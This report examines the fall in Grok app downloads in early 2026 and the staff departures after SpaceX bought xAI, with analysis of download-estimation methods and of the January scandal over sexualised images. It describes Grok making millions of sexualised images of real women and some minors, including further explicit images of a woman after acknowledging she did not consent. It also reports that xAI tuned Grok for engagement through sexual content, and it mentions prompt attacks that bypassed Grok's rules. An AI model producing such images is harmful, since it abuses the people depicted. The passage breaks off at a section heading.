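# Grok's fall in downloads in early 2026 and the staff departures at SpaceXAI

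## Grok, its maker and the sequence of events

Grok is an artificial intelligence chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2023. It answers questions, writes text and code, and makes and edits images. People use it inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on a website, or through a separate phone app. The analytics firm AppMagic estimates that the separate app was downloaded more than 20 million times in January 2026 and about 8.3 million times in April. More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok left between February, when the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, and mid-May. The order of events can help show whether the fall in downloads contributed to these departures or only coincided with them.

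### A chatbot inside a social network

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven others. He had complained that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was politically correct, and he wanted a "truth-seeking" alternative. xAI released the first version of Grok only to selected paying X subscribers. It then widened access in steps, and in December 2024 it opened Grok to everyone with an X account, with usage limits.

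Grok draws on posts from X as people write them, and X gives Grok access to a large audience. In its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, SpaceX described X as "a foundational distribution and data engine for our AI ecosystem". People can ask Grok questions under posts on X without installing the separate Grok app, so counts of Grok downloads don't include everyone who uses the chatbot.

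Grok's separate app came out after the chatbot itself. It launched on iPhones in Australia at the end of December 2024, then in India, and reached the United States in January 2025, when it was available in only six countries and had no Android version. Appfigures, in *Elon's ChatGPT Competitor Finally Got Its Own App*, estimated 184,000 US downloads in the first week. Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, had 96,000 in its own first week, while ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all started higher than Grok. Those three had large advertising budgets, whereas Grok had no paid advertising. Musk and others at X promoted the app there, and X sent a notification to at least some of its users, so the early installations probably came largely from X's existing audience. An Android version followed from February 2025, and the app later became available worldwide.

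People can pay for Grok through X or separately. X's Premium plans include fuller access to Grok, and the most expensive, Premium+, rose to $40 a month in the US when Grok 3 came out in February 2025. SuperGrok, which doesn't require an X subscription, costs $30 a month, and in July 2025 xAI added a $300-a-month tier for its most powerful model. When people misused Grok's image functions in early 2026, one of the company's first responses was to limit some of those functions to paying users.

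xAI released Grok-2, the first version that could make images, in August 2024, Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.1 that November. Grok had already caused a public scandal before the one in January 2026. In the week of Grok 4's release, it praised Hitler in replies on X, and xAI had to change the chatbot.

### Owners and names

Grok's maker has changed its owner or its name several times, so articles from different months can seem to describe different companies. In March 2025 Musk merged two companies he already controlled, xAI and X Corp. (the owner of X), in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion.

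On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, announced that it was buying xAI, and X along with it. The deal combined his space and AI ventures in one company, as Condon and O'Brien reported in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* (2026). People familiar with the terms put xAI's share of the $1.25 trillion combined valuation at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

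Musk's stated reason was that AI needs more electricity than the ground can supply, and that SpaceX could put data centres in orbit. According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), sceptics saw a more immediate benefit in that SpaceX could help xAI find the enormous sums it needed for chips, power and buildings. The accounts in the S-1 give this view some support. SpaceX's AI segment lost about $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 and a further $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the segment that contains the satellite-internet service Starlink earned $4.4 billion in 2025.

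Musk announced the next name in a post on 6 May 2026. He wrote that xAI would be dissolved as a separate company and that "it will just be SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX", as quoted in Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026). On the same day, the company announced that Anthropic would use Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI had built to train Grok. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the new logo and account name appeared on 6 July, but that official filings did not yet show the new brand.

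By then SpaceX had gone public, selling more than 555 million shares at $135 each and raising about $75 billion in the largest initial public offering up to that time. Trading began on 12 June. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the share price rose 19% on the first day, which put the company's value above $2 trillion.

In October, SpaceX renamed its Artificial Intelligence segment "Super Intelligence" in its third-quarter results, and the company's website adopted the brand SpaceXSI. The segment covers much more than Grok. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google alongside Grok and X. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) adds the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX had bought by then. A rise in the segment's revenue is therefore not evidence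 that more people are using Grok.

Below, "xAI" means the business up to 6 May 2026 and "SpaceXAI" the same business after that date. "Super Intelligence" refers only to the segment in SpaceX's third-quarter accounts.

### The two reports of May 2026

The download figures became widely known on 11 May 2026, when The Wall Street Journal published AppMagic's estimates. According to a summary of the report in Social Media Today, a trade publication, downloads of the separate app had fallen by nearly 60% from their January peak. The Journal also found that Grok lagged well behind its rivals among business customers.

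Within days The Information, a subscription news site on the technology industry, published Theo Wayt's article "The SpaceXAI Exodus". Several people with knowledge of the moves told the site that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on the Grok models had left since SpaceX's purchase in February, "through layoffs, firings and voluntary departures". That number did not include the co-founders who had left. The article had appeared by 16 May, when Briefs summarised it in *Musk's Newly Renamed SpaceXAI Has Lost Over 50 Researchers Since February* (2026).

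AppMagic estimates Grok's installations from outside the company, while The Information based its staff count on people who knew of individual moves. The download comparison starts from Grok's peak month, which makes the later fall look as steep as possible. The staff count starts from a takeover and includes people the company dismissed, so it does not show how many wanted to leave.

### Events from December 2025 to June 2026

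Most of the dates of government actions up to mid-February come from Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), a country-by-country list. The main accounts of the co-founders' exits are Nolan for January and February, and Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026) for March. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which appears under 26 January, is the EU law that requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content.

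| Date | Product and owner | Government action | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Dec 2025 | Requests to Grok to undress women in photographs become a trend on X | | |
| Jan 2026 (month) | Downloads of the separate app peak at more than 20 million | | Co-founder Greg Yang leaves |
| 2 Jan | | India's IT ministry tells X to remove obscene images and report within 72 hours | |
| 2 Jan | | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors | |
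| 7 Jan | | Australia's online-safety regulator says it is investigating | |
| 8 Jan | | European Commission orders X to keep Grok records until the end of 2026 | |
| 9 Jan | X limits Grok's image replies to paying subscribers | | |
| 10 Jan | | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 Jan | | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
| 12 Jan | | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opens an investigation of X | |
| 14 Jan | xAI announces limits on editing images of people | California's attorney general opens an investigation of xAI | |
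| 16 Jan | | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 20 Jan | | Brazil gives xAI 30 days to stop fake sexualised content | |
| 21 Jan | | The Philippines says it will restore access | |
| 23 Jan | | Malaysia restores access | |
| 26 Jan | | European Commission opens an investigation under the DSA | |
| 1 Feb | | Indonesia restores access | |
| 2 Feb | SpaceX announces its purchase of xAI | | |
| 3 Feb | | Paris prosecutors search X's office | |
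| 3 Feb | | Britain's data-protection regulator opens investigations of X and xAI | |
| 9 Feb | | | Co-founder Tony Wu leaves |
| 10 Feb | | | Co-founder Jimmy Ba announces his departure |
| 17 Feb | | Ireland's Data Protection Commission opens an investigation | |
| Feb | | | xAI regroups into four teams and lays off some employees |
| Week of 9 Mar | | | Co-founder Zihang Dai leaves |
| 12 Mar | Musk says xAI "was not built right" and is being rebuilt | | Co-founder Guodong Zhang announces his departure |
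| By 16 Mar | | | Co-founder Toby Pohlen leaves |
| By 19 Mar | xAI restricts its image tool to paying users on the app and website | | |
| 25 Mar | | The city of Baltimore sues xAI | |
| Late Mar | | | Ross Nordeen, the last co-founder besides Musk, leaves |
| 10 Apr | | | Finance chief Anthony Armstrong leaves; SpaceX's Michael Nicolls becomes president of xAI |
| 20 Apr | | Musk does not attend a hearing called by Paris prosecutors | |
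| 21 Apr | SpaceX gains an option to buy Cursor | | |
| Apr (month) | Downloads of the separate app fall to about 8.3 million | | |
| 6 May | Musk says xAI will become SpaceXAI | | |
| 6 May | Anthropic agrees to rent Colossus 1 | | |
| 11 May | The Wall Street Journal reports the fall in downloads | | |
| 14 May | SpaceXAI releases an early version of its coding tool, Grok Build | | |
| By 16 May | | | The Information reports more than 50 departures |
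| 20 May | SpaceX's S-1 becomes public | | |
| May | | | SpaceXAI lays off about ten people and reorganises the Grok team |
| 11 June | | Canada's privacy commissioner finds that Grok broke privacy law | |
| 12 June | SpaceX shares begin trading | | |
| 16 June | SpaceX announces that it will buy Cursor for $60 billion | | |

Grok's downloads peaked during the controversy over sexualised images and fell afterwards. The trend for generating these images took hold in late December and was drawing worldwide attention in the first days of January, the month downloads peaked. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Social Media Today, also connected the two, reporting that the peak came while Grok was producing thousands of unauthorised, sexually suggestive images an hour.

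The order of events fits two explanations for the fall in downloads. The scandal may have put off people who would otherwise have installed the app. Alternatively, the image functions and the publicity around them may have attracted many new users in January, and fewer came after X and xAI restricted those functions. Social Media Today leans towards the second explanation, saying that the restrictions "apparently shrunk audience interest". Monthly totals cannot confirm either one because they do not show whether most of January's downloads came before or after the limits of 9 and 14 January.

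## What the download figure measures and how far it fell

AppMagic put Grok's downloads at more than 20 million in January 2026 and about 8.3 million in April. Both figures come from a Wall Street Journal article by Georgia Wells, which *Grok AI Lags So Far Behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini* (Low, 2026) reproduces. SpaceX didn't respond to the Journal's request for comment. The app stores don't publish monthly counts for individual apps, so outsiders have to estimate them. Google Play shows only a broad band for the number of installs since launch, and AppBrain, a site that tracks Android apps, puts Grok in the band from 100 million to a billion.

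### From chart positions to download counts

Apple and Google publish charts of the leading free apps in each country. Analytics firms record these charts and collect real download counts from developers who agree to share them. According to AppTweak's *Get Worldwide App Download & Revenue Estimates for any App*, the firm plots the known daily downloads of many apps against their chart positions and fits a curve through the points. For an app whose downloads it doesn't know, AppTweak looks up the chart position and reads the likely number off the curve. The curve is more accurate for countries and categories where the firm has more data. Adding up the daily estimates for all countries over a month gives a worldwide monthly total.

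AppMagic similarly derives downloads from positions in the "Top Free" charts across all countries, according to its report *Mobile Market Landscape 2026*. Some publishers also give AppMagic their own figures, which it uses to build its mathematical model, according to a company description on SourceForge, a software directory. In PocketGamer.biz's *AppMagic’s CEO on raising $3m, market intelligence price wars* (2024), AppMagic's founder, Max Samorukov, said he expected estimates of sales outside the app stores to be less accurate, because in the stores the firm can see how apps rank against each other.

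Other firms use more kinds of data. Apptopia's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?* describes models built on figures from more than 225,000 apps. The firm also collects 35 kinds of public information about each app, including its rank, ratings and price, every hour in more than 50 countries.

Chart positions show the order of apps but not how far apart their download counts are. *Another Billion Dollar Month* (Ariel, 2026) gives estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures for the three most downloaded apps of January 2026, which were ChatGPT with 56 million downloads, TikTok with 43 million and Instagram with 42 million. First place was therefore 13 million downloads ahead of second, while second was only 1 million ahead of third. An app can also climb because the apps above it lost downloads. In early January, Grok rose from 44th to 4th place on Apple's chart and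 from 62nd to 13th on Google's, according to Molla, in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings*. Those moves are good evidence of a surge, but a firm still needs its curve relating rank to downloads to estimate how many downloads they represent.

Apptopia says that an app's chart rank depends on activity by existing users as well as downloads. A model that estimates downloads from rank could therefore overstate new installations of an app whose existing users are unusually active.

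### What counts as one download

Apptopia's *Mobile app downloads explained* defines a download as a "net-new install". Someone who deletes and later reinstalls an app counts once, as does someone who changes phones but keeps the same store account. Apple's *Metric definitions* describes the separate counts that developers receive for first-time downloads, redownloads and total downloads. An estimate will be higher if a firm calibrates its model on total downloads rather than first-time downloads only.

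If AppMagic follows the same convention as Apptopia, about 8.3 million store accounts installed Grok for the first time in April. That is nearly 12 million fewer than in January, but it doesn't mean that 12 million people stopped using Grok. The app was still gaining new users in April, only more slowly. The millions who installed it in January couldn't be counted again in later months, even if they deleted Grok and came back, so some decline after a surge is likely even when an app stays popular.

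Download counts can mislead, and Apptopia gives the example of a technology publication that used them to judge how users had received Snapchat's 2018 redesign. The people installing Snapchat then had never seen the old design, so downloads were a poor measure of how existing users had reacted.

AppMagic's estimates cover Apple's App Store and Google Play, except in China, where they cover only the App Store. They exclude independent Android stores everywhere. Within the two stores, most of Grok's downloads come from Android, and India and the United States lead by a wide margin, according to Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* (2026).

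### How large the errors are

Apptopia puts its margin of error at 20% for absolute numbers and says it is better at identifying trends and growth rates. It holds back some of the real download data that developers share and compares its estimates with those figures each month. This test measures accuracy across many apps, so it can't show how far off the estimate for Grok is, especially in a month as unusual as January.

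Comparing different firms' estimates gives a rougher but more independent check. For 2025, AppMagic estimated 990 million downloads of ChatGPT and 474 million of Google's Gemini. *The most downloaded AI apps in 2025*, by AppTweak's marketing chief, De Clerck, reports AppTweak's figures as 845.2 million and 305.2 million. Both firms covered the App Store and Google Play worldwide, yet AppMagic's estimates were 17% higher for ChatGPT and 55% higher for Gemini. Mordi (2026) reports that the analytics firm Similarweb estimated about 16 million Grok downloads in January 2026, compared with AppMagic's 20 million or more.

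These gaps are a good reason not to take 20 million or 8.3 million as exact. They affect the percentage fall less, because both numbers come from the same firm. If AppMagic overstates Grok's downloads by a quarter every month, the percentage fall stays the same. It would be wrong only if the proportional error changed between January and April.

On 12 May, the day after the Journal's article, Sensor Tower (2026), a larger analytics firm, announced that it had bought AppMagic. PocketGamer.biz's *Why Sensor Tower acquired rival AppMagic* reports that Sensor Tower's chief revenue officer, Tom Cui, said there were no plans to merge the two firms' data or methods. The sale alone is therefore no reason to think that AppMagic's later figures aren't comparable with its earlier ones.

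### The fall from January to April

AppMagic estimated "more than" 20 million downloads in January, so by its estimates the fall to 8.3 million was at least (20 − 8.3) ÷ 20, or 58.5%. If the January total were 22 million, the fall would be 62%.

Downloads fell by an average of about 25% a month between January and April, since the cube root of 8.3 ÷ 20 is about 0.746. At that steady rate, Grok would have had 14.9 million downloads in February and 11.1 million in March. The Journal gave no figures for those months, and the real decline may have been steeper at first and slower later.

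January also has one more day than April. In daily terms, downloads went from about 645,000 to about 277,000, a fall of 57%.

Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a drop this large. If AppMagic's estimates have the 20% margin of error that Apptopia gives for its own, January's downloads could have been as low as 16 million and April's as high as 10 million, which would still be a fall of 38%. If the errors ran the other way, the fall would be 72%.

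### April compared with the months before the peak

The months before January are a fairer starting point for measuring the fall than January itself, when downloads peaked. According to Appfigures, Grok's downloads were modest in early 2025, surged in April, dipped slightly over the summer and grew faster in the autumn. Appfigures also warned that January had been strong for AI apps in general, and said it would wait for February and March before calling Grok's rise a trend. But the general rise probably explains only a small part of Grok's peak. Combined downloads of the ten most downloaded apps rose 6% from December to January by Ariel's count, while Grok's rose roughly 43% according to Similarweb.

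Mordi gives monthly estimates for late 2025 and doesn't name the data firm for November, but the December figures match Similarweb's. For 2025 as a whole, De Clerck reports 87.7 million Grok downloads, an average of 7.3 million a month.

Estimates for the months after April are scarcer and rougher. The app tracker AppGoblin published one figure at the end of 2025, in *Grok • Smartest AI Advisor*, and another in early June 2026, in *Grok*. The latest estimate, from AppSprint's *Grok AI monthly downloads estimate*, is dated 11 October 2026 and covers only Apple's store.

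| Period | Estimated monthly downloads | Stores | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, average | 7.3 million | Both | AppTweak, in De Clerck |
| Nov 2025 | About 10 million | Both | Probably Similarweb, in Mordi |
| Dec 2025 | About 11 million | Both | Similarweb, in Mordi |
| Late Dec 2025 | 5.2 million | Probably Google Play only | AppGoblin |
| Jan 2026 | About 16 million | Both | Similarweb, in Mordi |
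| Jan 2026 | More than 20 million | Both | AppMagic, in Low |
| Jan 2026 | 7 million | App Store only | Appfigures, in Ariel |
| Apr 2026 | About 8.3 million | Both | AppMagic, in Low |
| Early June 2026 | 5.9 million | Unclear | AppGoblin |
| Oct 2026 | 3 million | App Store only | AppSprint |

April's 8.3 million downloads were about 25% below December's figure and 17% below November's. However, the April figure comes from AppMagic and the earlier two from Similarweb, and AppMagic's estimate for January was at least a quarter higher than Similarweb's. If the same gap existed in December, AppMagic's figure for that month would have been nearly 14 million, and April's would be about 40% lower. This adjustment is crude because it relies only on January, which was an exceptional month. With or without it, April was below the level Grok had reached just before the peak.

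Daily figures also suggest this. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports around 500,000 downloads a day in late December and close to 1 million in early January. April's average of 277,000 a day is little more than half the late December rate, although the surge may already have begun in late December. Downloads were probably falling before January ended. If Grok gained a million downloads a day in the first week, a monthly total of 20 million leaves an average of about 540,000 a day for the rest of the month.

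April's downloads were 14% above AppTweak's monthly average for 2025. But AppTweak's estimates for ChatGPT and Gemini were well below AppMagic's, so on AppMagic's scale April may have been slightly below the 2025 average. Grok most likely lost both the January surge and the growth of the previous autumn, and returned to roughly its average level for 2025.

It is harder to tell whether the decline continued after April. AppGoblin's total rose from 72 million installations in late December to 116.3 million in early June, an average of about 8.5 million a month. Its figure for the latest month was only 5.9 million, which would fit a continuing decline. But the earlier page appears to count the Android app, while the later one describes the iPhone app, so the two totals may not be comparable. AppSprint's 3 million for October is less than half of Appfigures' 7 million for the same store in January,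 but these figures also come from different firms, and AppSprint doesn't give a month-by-month series. The later figures don't suggest that downloads returned to January's level, but they're too weak to support a precise rate of decline.

### Why a quarterly figure showed growth

Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) reached a much more favourable result for the same months. It found that US downloads of Grok rose 29% in the first quarter of 2026 from the quarter before, after growing 13% in the last quarter of 2025. Apptopia concluded that Grok's growth was speeding up again.

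Both findings can be true, because a quarterly total combines the peak month with the months that follow it. Suppose an app has 10 million downloads in each month from October to December, 30 million in all, then 18 million in January, 12 million in February and 8.7 million in March. The new quarter's total is 38.7 million, 29% higher than the previous quarter's, even though monthly downloads fell by more than half from January to March and ended lower than in any month of the previous quarter.

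A similar calculation is possible with the worldwide estimates for Grok. If downloads fell by a steady 25% a month from AppMagic's January figure, the first quarter's total was about 46 million. Mordi's figures for November and December add up to 21 million, and October was lower than November, so the total for the last quarter of 2025 was at most 31 million. Raising that by 25% to allow for AppMagic's higher estimates gives about 39 million. Worldwide downloads would then have grown by at least 18% between the two quarters, even though they fell every month after January. April, the month in the Journal's comparison, is outside Apptopia's quarter.

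Apptopia's download figure also covers only the United States, while AppMagic's covers the world. India has nearly as many Grok downloads as the US, according to Appfigures, so a sharp fall in India would lower AppMagic's total and leave Apptopia's unchanged. The company would lose little money from such a fall, because India had contributed just 2% of the app's revenue and the US more than half.

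## The image-editing feature behind the January peak

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account have Grok alter a photograph. Users could press an "edit image" button, which the Indian fact-checking site BOOM dates to late December. They could also reply to someone else's photo with a request to Grok, which then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where everyone, including the person pictured, could see it.

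*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making a fake sexual image of someone used to take several steps. A user had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with a single reply. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in nearly all of those, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. In at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts, the user asked for an image.

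The trend grew sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. According to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

People could edit images on X without the separate Grok app, so the connection with app downloads is indirect. The altered pictures advertised Grok to everyone who saw the threads, and news coverage reached many more people. The app could also make and edit images privately, with looser limits than on X. Its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, had offered a "Spicy" setting for sexual material since August 2025. When X began charging for image requests in January, the app became a free alternative.

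### Harm to the people in the images

Most of the targets were women, and many had posted only an ordinary photo of themselves. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in just 6% of Grok's images. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, was one target with a public profile. Fortune (2026) reported her saying that Grok acknowledged she did not consent and then made more explicit images of her. Other women told her of similar experiences. She began legal action against xAI in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

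The harm can last well beyond the first shock. Fontana and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which showed that victims also suffered isolation and broken relationships. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit, saw users blame women for having posted a photo at all. Users also targeted men, though in CIR's *Grok’d* the requests about men were less often openly sexual and more often meant to humiliate, sometimes with racial caricatures.

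Some of the pictures showed children. In several cases that Bouchaud examined, teenagers had asked Grok for a harmless picture of themselves, and Grok then made sexual or degrading versions when other users asked for them. The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which handles reports of child sexual abuse material in Britain, found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum. Forum users said they had made the images with Grok Imagine, and the foundation's analysts thought this likely. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the foundation had found nothing so clearly illegal among Grok's images on X.

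### How many images Grok made

Researchers and journalists counted the images in different ways. Bouchaud, of the research group AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini model to sort a sample and checked 100 images by hand. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours, on 5 and 6 January according to TechSpot. Bloomberg published her count in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand.

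The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used AI to help classify a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* republishes its figures. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate.

| Count | Dates | Sample | What it counted | Result |
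|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 images | People in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in sexual-looking fluid | 65% of images, or about 3 million in all |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million from 31 Dec to 8 Jan |
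| Oh | 5–6 Jan | 24 hours of images | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| CIR | 7 Jan | 1,625 requests in one hour | Sexualised requests | 98% of those about women, 66% of those about men |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of conversations |

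CCDH's estimate is higher than the Times's partly because it includes men and children. Its definition also covers ordinary swimwear, and CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so the three million include some pictures that are not abusive. With a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because CCDH found only 101 sexualised images of them. It scaled these up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error.

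Oh's hourly figure comes to about 160,000 sexualised images a day. The Times's estimate averages 200,000 a day and CCDH's about 270,000, so the three roughly agree on the scale. They differ more on the share of Grok's images that were sexualised, which Oh put at 85%, the highest of any count. If that percentage comes from the same 24 hours, she saw about 190,000 images in all, while the Times's data show an average of nearly 490,000 a day. She probably missed many of Grok's harmless pictures, or the volume that day was unusually low.

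CIR found its requests by searching for keywords, so its percentages describe only abusive requests, and the share of all requests that were abusive is unknown from its data. BOOM cites a similar count by Reuters, which in ten minutes recorded 102 attempts to undress women. Fontana and colleagues used the strictest definition. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one person reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526. A second reviewer might have classified some differently, since annotators sometimes disagreed on a smaller test set.

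All of these counts cover images on X, so they don't measure how many people made such pictures in the separate Grok app, whose downloads rose and fell.

### The limits on X, the website and the app

On 4 January X promised to act against illegal content. Musk said people who used Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X introduced its first technical limit on 8 or 9 January (reports differ, perhaps because of time zones), restricting image requests to paying subscribers. The number of images dropped considerably. Critics objected that X was now charging for abuse, although CIR pointed out that payment details make offenders easier to trace. The restriction applied only on X, and CIR found that Grok's free website still made images that undressed people, including minors.

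On 14 January X went further and said that nobody, including subscribers, could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also said it would stop users from creating such images where the law forbids them, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) reports that people in the United States could still make them in the app after the announcement.

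The limits worked much better on X than elsewhere. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. This was too early for the ban on revealing clothing to have had much effect, so the paywall or some unannounced filter probably caused most of the drop. After the ban, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The website and app could produce full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people who appeared to be minors.

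The abuse continued on X at a lower level. Fontana and colleagues confirmed cases throughout their February and March data, with a daily share that averaged 3% and once rose slightly above 6%. Nine users accounted for a fifth of all cases. The 3% average isn't directly comparable with Bouchaud's 53%, because Bouchaud counted any picture of a person in minimal clothing. But people were also making far fewer images of any kind. Grok produced an image in only 2.5% of the conversations the researchers collected, whereas at least a quarter of the mentions in late December had asked for one.

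By 19 March xAI had restricted the image tool to paying users in the app and on the website as well. This was the first paywall that applied directly to people who installed the app.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He also said that Grok would refuse illegal requests, and that xAI fixed the problem at once when "adversarial hacking" of prompts bypassed its rules. He said Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" for American users who switched on the adult settings. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs. The company didn't answer detailed questions from The Washington Post or The New York Times.

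### Sexual content and engagement

xAI had warnings well before January. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told it in August 2025 that Grok's image generator was close to being a nudification tool, according to BOOM. X's own safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Siddiqui and colleagues learned this from people who knew of the discussions, and more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI spoke to them about the company's wider approach.

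These accounts describe an effort to keep people talking to Grok for longer. Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. In the summer of 2025 xAI released Ani, an animated companion instructed to be jealous, possessive and sexual. The company had once told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it, but it had relaxed this rule by that summer. One person who worked on the image generator had been seeing requests to undress people since the spring, and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them.

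Former employees also told The Wall Street Journal that Grok's settings for sexualised content "spurred engagement", according to Low. In a later report by The Information, summarised by Herald Business, two former employees said that more than half of Grok's traffic involved pornographic images and videos, sexual role-play or other adult content. If they are right, sexual content remained a major use of Grok after the limits. This evidence concerns existing users, though, not new downloads.

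### Whether the feature made the peak and the limits ended it

Weekly download figures for the whole period aren't public, but chart positions and a few Android counts can be compared with the dates of the limits. The iPhone ranks for December, mid-January and April come from daily pages from the analytics firm Similarweb, including *Grok app analytics for January 13*. The May Google Play rank comes from Tech Dev Notes, a small app-tracking site.

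| Date | Limit | Chart position or installations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Dec | | 15th on the US iPhone chart (Similarweb) |
| 26 Dec | | 44th on Apple's chart, 62nd on Google's (Molla) |
| Week to 28 Dec | | 773,500 Android installations (AppGoblin) |
| 8–9 Jan | X restricts image requests to subscribers | 4th on Apple's chart and 13th on Google's soon afterwards (Molla) |
| 13 Jan | | 7th on the US iPhone chart (Similarweb) |
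| 14 Jan | X bars images of real people in revealing clothing; blocks by location announced | |
| A week in the second half of Jan | | 2.8 million Android installations (AppGoblin) |
| By 19 Mar | xAI restricts the image tool in the app and on the website to paying users | |
| 17 Apr | | 22nd on the US iPhone chart (Similarweb) |
| May | | 77th on the US Google Play chart (Tech Dev Notes) |

The feature and the publicity around it are the best explanation for the surge in early January. Daily downloads roughly doubled just as the images spread. Musk credited Grok's "up-to-the-second information", but the chatbot's last major version, Grok 4.1, had been out since November, so it doesn't explain the timing. By contrast, ChatGPT had its biggest month ever in January, which Ariel linked to OpenAI's new GPT-5.2 model.

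The climb from 44th to 4th place makes the effect look larger than it was. Grok was already 15th on the US iPhone chart in early December, and its drop to 44th on the day after Christmas, when many people were setting up new devices, was probably seasonal.

By Similarweb's estimates, as Mordi reports them, Grok's downloads rose about 12% from November to December. At that rate, January would have had about 12.3 million downloads, but the estimate was 16 million. The extra 3.7 million is a little under a quarter of the total. Applying the same proportion to AppMagic's January figure of 20 million gives a rough estimate of 4.6 million extra downloads. Losing all of them would explain about 40% of the fall from January to April, which was nearly 12 million. If we assume instead that downloads would otherwise have stayed at December's level, the share rises to just over half.

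The other half of the explanation, that the limits ended the surge, does not fit the January figures well. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Sensor Tower figures showing that downloads from 1 to 19 January were on average 72% higher than on the same days in December. If downloads had returned to December's level once X introduced its paywall, they would have had to average 2.7 times that level over the first eight days to produce the 72% rise, but Kantrowitz reported only a doubling.

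Android installations also stayed high after the second set of limits. AppGoblin's page lists an app update of 22 January, and its running total dates the page to no later than about 25 January, so the week it describes fell between about 15 and 25 January. Grok gained 2.8 million Android installations that week, up from an average of 2.1 million in the previous three weeks and more than three times as many as in the last full week of December. The limits on X may have sent people to the app, where they could still edit images without paying.

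The March paywall is more likely to have reduced downloads, because it charged for something the app had offered free. April's low total came after the paywall, but without monthly figures for February and March, it is unclear how much of the fall came before it.

Downloads could also have fallen even without the limits on image editing. The news coverage probably led some people to install Grok in January instead of in the spring. Competition also grew. Apptopia (2026) found that Claude's share of daily US chatbot users rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February. Claude reached first place on the US iPhone chart for the first time on 28 February, almost three weeks before xAI introduced its paywall in the app.

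## Country blocks and official investigations

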